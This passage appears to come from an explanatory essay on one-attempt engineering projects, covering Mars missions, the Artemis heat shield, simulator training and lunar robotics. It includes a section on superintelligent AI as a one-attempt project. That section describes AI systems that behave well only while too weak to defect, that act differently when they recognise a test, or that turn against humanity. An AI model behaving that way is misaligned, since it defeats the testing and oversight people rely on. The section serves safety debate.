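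The objection is stronger when it concerns practice. Developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems whose solutions a computer can check, so proving theorems may be a very familiar task for a model even when a particular theorem has no precedent. The results show that such practice can carry over to problems far harder than any with a known solution, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

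The comparison with Apollo also assumes that the model had not already seen the answer in someone's unpublished work. This can be hard to establish. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had already spread among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. In the Riemann case, Masullo had made at least one unpublished attempt, but Persiflage describes it as a completely different argument.

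## Physical projects that allow one attempt

Some physical projects, unlike mathematical proofs, allow only one attempt. Engineers cannot bring a spacecraft back from Mars to repair it, for example. The Moon-landing argument matters most for these projects, because a learner that has to fail many times first is no use for them. They are also the hardest test for causal models, because engineers may not discover what their model left out until it is too late to correct it.

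### Two lost Mars missions

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) uses two NASA missions to argue that careful engineers who know the physics can still fail at a project they cannot retry.

The first is Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and launched in September 1992. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser (the chemical that lets fuel burn without air) leaked slowly through a valve during the flight, and their vapours collected in the feed lines and exploded when the spacecraft prepared its engine for arrival.

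NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew all the relevant physics and chemistry. But no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. A valve that leaks a thousandth of a gram an hour would leak 0.024 grams in a one-day test but almost 8 grams in a 330-day flight. In Yudkowsky's words, "The training distribution is not the deployment distribution", so no statistical guarantee from the tests applied to the flight. He still thinks the engineers' knowledge was useful, since the mission would have failed much sooner without it.

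Yudkowsky's other example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers foresaw that something might go wrong after launch, so they made it possible to send the lander new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and after that no correction could reach the lander. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but don't remove its weight. Similarly, the link didn't bring the lander within physical reach, so nobody could repair it once the link failed.

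Yudkowsky chose Viking 1 and Mars Observer because they ended badly, and he doesn't estimate how often such projects succeed. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for more than six years on a mission planned for 90 days. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a project can fail despite a correct causal model, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Like the early Ranger flights, Mars Observer failed because of its hardware, although the calculated path was sound.

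### The first superintelligent AI

Yudkowsky thinks that building the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, will allow only one attempt. If it turned against people and killed everyone, nobody would be left to build a corrected version. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to do that, so the safety ideas they test on those systems must also work on a much stronger one.

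Yudkowsky expects the step from testing a weak AI system to running a powerful one to be much bigger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. NASA's engineers understood conditions in space far better than AI researchers understand what happens inside their models. An AI system may also behave well only while it is too weak to get away with behaving badly. He compares testing it at that stage to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

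The usual reply is that developers can test many parts of the problem in advance. They can look for deceptive behaviour in weaker models, try out ways to monitor it and fix what doesn't work. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed that there will be critical attempts, but he expects preparation with weaker systems, including using them to do safety research, to change the chance of disaster substantially. He added that Yudkowsky seldom discusses the most plausible reasons for expecting such work to help.

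Yudkowsky answers that he never denied people can learn from earlier systems, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. Many steps in a project can be retried even if the project as a whole allows only one attempt. For example, a new shoe company can test many shoe designs, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business before its money runs out. France could lose many skirmishes to Germany in 1940, but it could not refight the war once the German army had come through the Ardennes.

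The same distinction helps in counting attempts for premise 2. The Apollo teams made thousands of tests and rehearsals, but the first landing still had to bring its crew home. Apollo 11 was therefore a one-attempt project in Yudkowsky's sense, and it succeeded. His answer establishes what kind of problem superintelligence is, but, as several commenters noted, its difficulty depends on how much of what developers learn from weaker systems carries over. Two Mars missions are not enough evidence to determine how much does.

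Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed at such projects mainly by choosing ones that should work according to well-understood science, then working very hard to prevent surprises. An aerospace engineer could not use the same methods to make a virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the virus would look like. Yudkowsky is also pessimistic because he thinks superintelligence is more like the virus than the space probe. His argument is close to premise 2, since he makes a causal model the starting point for any project that has to work the first time.

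A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested two ways to make a critical attempt safer. One is to run very realistic tests beforehand, so that the real attempt isn't the first. The other is to add monitoring and backup systems that make a failure recoverable. The commenter also pointed out that an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem rocket engineers don't have.

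The same commenter expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If there are two independent attempts and each has a one-third chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

### The Artemis heat shield

NASA also relied on a mistaken model in Artemis, its current Moon program, but found the mistake on a flight without a crew. In December 2022, the Orion capsule of Artemis I returned from the Moon and landed safely, but pieces had broken off its heat shield in more than 100 places. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* quotes NASA's inspector general, who wrote that the charred layer had worn away differently than engineers predicted.

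The shield is made of Avcoat, a resin that contains silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. The heat of re-entry chars its outer layer, and gas from the resin carries heat away as it escapes through the char. For the Apollo capsules, workers injected Avcoat by hand into the cells of a honeycomb frame. For Artemis I, NASA used 186 moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but let less gas through (Marín, *Artemisa II*, 2026).

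Artemis I also returned by a different kind of path, a skip entry. The capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it, then made its final descent. According to NASA, heating decreased between the two dips, so char formed more slowly while the resin continued to give off gas. The gas could not escape, and the pressure cracked the shield. NASA had tested for the effects of a skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. Those rates produced char that let the gas out, so the tests did not reveal a fault that appeared only under milder conditions. The fuel pipe that broke on Apollo 6 had passed its ground tests for a similar reason.

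To find the cause, the engineers cut about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests. Some areas of the shield happened to let more gas through than the rest, and those areas had not cracked. The engineers then put a test block with both the more and the less permeable Avcoat into an arc jet, a machine that blasts samples with extremely hot gas. They had improved the machine to reproduce the milder heating of the real flight, and this time the test also reproduced the cracks. The comparison is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because the engineers changed how much gas could escape and kept the heating the same.

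The shield for Artemis II was already built, and it let even less gas through than the first one (Fortune, 2026). NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path. It would enter the atmosphere more steeply and spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. Marín writes that the plan was to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13.

Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reports that the change cut how far the capsule could fly after atmospheric entry, from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left less room to avoid bad weather at the landing site. A critic quoted by Scientific American before the flight thought the mission would probably end well, but objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

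Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and landed on 10 April 2026. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed that the heat shield had performed as expected. It lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports NASA's estimate that cracking and char loss both fell to about a tenth of their Artemis I levels. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reports that some bolts also melted unexpectedly on Artemis I. NASA changed the bolts' design slightly and added insulation, and Marín reports no such wear after the second flight.

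One safe return is weak evidence that the shield was safe, since a shield with a one in ten chance of failing would still bring the crew home nine times out of ten. The count of damaged places is much better evidence that the engineers had understood the cause, because they predicted the effect of a path that this kind of shield had never flown. That fits premise 2 well. But they understood the cause only because an earlier flight had contradicted their first model, and they had flown it without a crew partly to find such mistakes. From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use Avcoat that lets more gas through, which should allow longer flights through the atmosphere again.

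### Practice in a simulator

A learned system can prepare for its first real attempt much as the Apollo crews did, by practising in a simulator. People base the simulator's physics on known equations or on measurements of real equipment. A reinforcement-learning system can then practise there as often as necessary without destroying anything. Dreamer 4 also practised before it played the real game, but it learned its simulator from recordings.

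The main danger is that the system will depend on details that are true only in the simulator. Suppose a lander is falling towards the Moon at 50 m/s. The Moon's gravity speeds it up by 1.62 m/s every second, while its engine at full power slows it by 4 m/s every second. The net slowing is 2.38 m/s², so the distance it needs to stop is

50² / (2 × 2.38) = 525 metres

If the simulated engine always has exactly this strength, the system can learn to land perfectly by firing at full power from 525 metres. If the real engine is 3% weaker, firing from the same height will make the lander hit the ground at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

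Engineers reduce this danger by deliberately varying the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. Before each practice run, the computer draws a new set of values, ξ, for everything the engineers are unsure about. Training then looks for the weights w with the highest average reward across all these versions of the world:

maximise the average of R(w, ξ) over all the values of ξ

In the lander example, the engineers might vary the engine's strength by up to 5% in either direction. Firing at 525 metres would then cause a crash whenever the engine was weaker than expected. The system would do better to fire at 573 metres or higher, then adjust the thrust using its measured speed and height. That learned habit would work for every engine in the range. But if the real engine were 10% weaker than expected, the lander would crash at 15 m/s even if it fired at full power from 573 metres.

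In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, used this method on a fusion experiment. Their machine, a tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, inside a ring-shaped vessel. The controller had to adjust the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to keep the plasma in the right shape and away from the walls.

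The researchers trained a neural network in a simulator based on the known physics of plasmas and magnetic coils. The simulator could not predict some properties well, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, so they varied these within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also penalised the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. The network then controlled the real plasma without further training. In a basic demonstration, the edge of the plasma was typically within 0.8 cm of its target, in a vessel whose half-width is 26 cm. In another experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which nobody had done before on that machine.

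This is a real success on a first attempt, though the conditions were fairly forgiving, since a conventional controller started each plasma before the network took over and the team could repeat an experiment that failed. The network had the dense coverage that premise 3 requires, but a computer had generated it from a causal model. The method therefore depends on people knowing which quantities matter and how far they might vary. A simulator of Mars Observer would have helped only if someone had thought to include a leaking valve.

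### A network for landing on the Moon

A neural network can also learn a lunar landing directly from the laws of motion. Wang (2026), in *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization*, describes a network that controls a lander's final descent. Its equations for speed and mass are

change in velocity per second = (T/m) × direction of thrust + g

change in mass per second = −T / (I × g₀)

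Here T is the thrust, m the lander's mass, g the Moon's gravity and g₀ the gravity at the Earth's surface. The quantity I measures how efficiently the engine uses propellant.

The network was trained without example landings. Training penalised it whenever its path broke these equations or the mathematical conditions that the best path must satisfy. Wang also built the formula for the best thrust into the network, so the network did not have to learn it. The starting position, velocity and mass varied during training, but only within a fixed range.

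Wang tested the trained network from six starting states spread across that range, then in 80 more runs with random starting states. Its landings agreed closely with solutions from an independent conventional method. That method has to solve the problem again for each new starting state and sometimes fails to find an answer. The network needs only a small, fixed amount of calculation, which is useful on a spacecraft's computer.

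Wang's network needed no real flights because people had already supplied the physics, which the network in Chollet's launch example had to learn from up to millions of launches. Wang's network also handled starting states it had not trained on, but the tests covered only descents that began within the planned range.

All the landings took place in simulation, using equations like those in training, so they could not reveal a mistake in the equations. For example, Wang's model treats the Moon's gravity as constant during the descent. That is reasonable over a short distance, but errors in a gravity model were part of the reason Apollo 11 missed its target. Wang also notes that several recent commercial landers have tipped over or landed with little margin for error.

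### Actions that a robot cannot undo

Most projects that allow only one attempt still contain many steps that can be retried. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses this fact to make an unreliable planner safer. A general-purpose AI model plans repairs at an uncrewed lunar base, and a separate program decides whether the robot may carry out each step.

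The program lets the robot take reversible steps based on the planner's assumptions, because a wrong assumption only wastes time. Before an irreversible step, the robot must check every condition the step depends on. In one example, a power unit has failed and the only working spare parts are inside another unit that is still switched on. Pulling one out would permanently damage its connector, so the robot must first ask Earth for permission, which takes about five minutes. While it waits, it can safely remove the broken part.

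In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the robot never took an irreversible step under the wrong conditions. A rival method that always acted on its assumptions did so in 7% of trials. The robot also completed 20 of 21 missions with unexpected faults, while conventional procedures written in advance completed none. Checking everything before every step would also have been safe, but slower. With the new method, the typical mission took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run, compared with 1.50 times with full checking.

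These results suggest that a system can safely handle some situations its makers did not foresee, even if its planner makes mistakes. But people still have to know which steps are irreversible and what to check before each one. For example, a program that classed driving as reversible would have allowed the Mars rover Spirit to drive onto what seemed to be ordinary ground in 2009, where it broke through a crust and never got free.

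### Driverless cars and rare situations

Driverless cars have had far more real experience than any lander, but they can still meet a situation their makers did not prepare them for well enough. For example, a car might come to a freeway where police cars are blocking every lane.

Freeways and police cars are both familiar, but this combination is rare. A person who sees it understands that the police want everyone to stop, and does not treat their cars as slow traffic to overtake. A driverless car whose model lacked this understanding might try to pass the police cars.

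Driverless cars can be very safe in ordinary traffic. Waymo has found in its own analyses that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This counts heavily against Chollet's 2017 example of a network that has to die many times to learn to avoid cars.

An average over many miles is a poor measure of how cars handle rare situations. If a car met a police roadblock once in ten million miles, a record of 100 million miles would contain only about ten of them, and a mistake would not appear in the injury figures unless someone was hurt. When cars share software, a fault in one is likely to be in all of them, but it is also possible to correct every car at once if someone notices the fault before it does serious harm.
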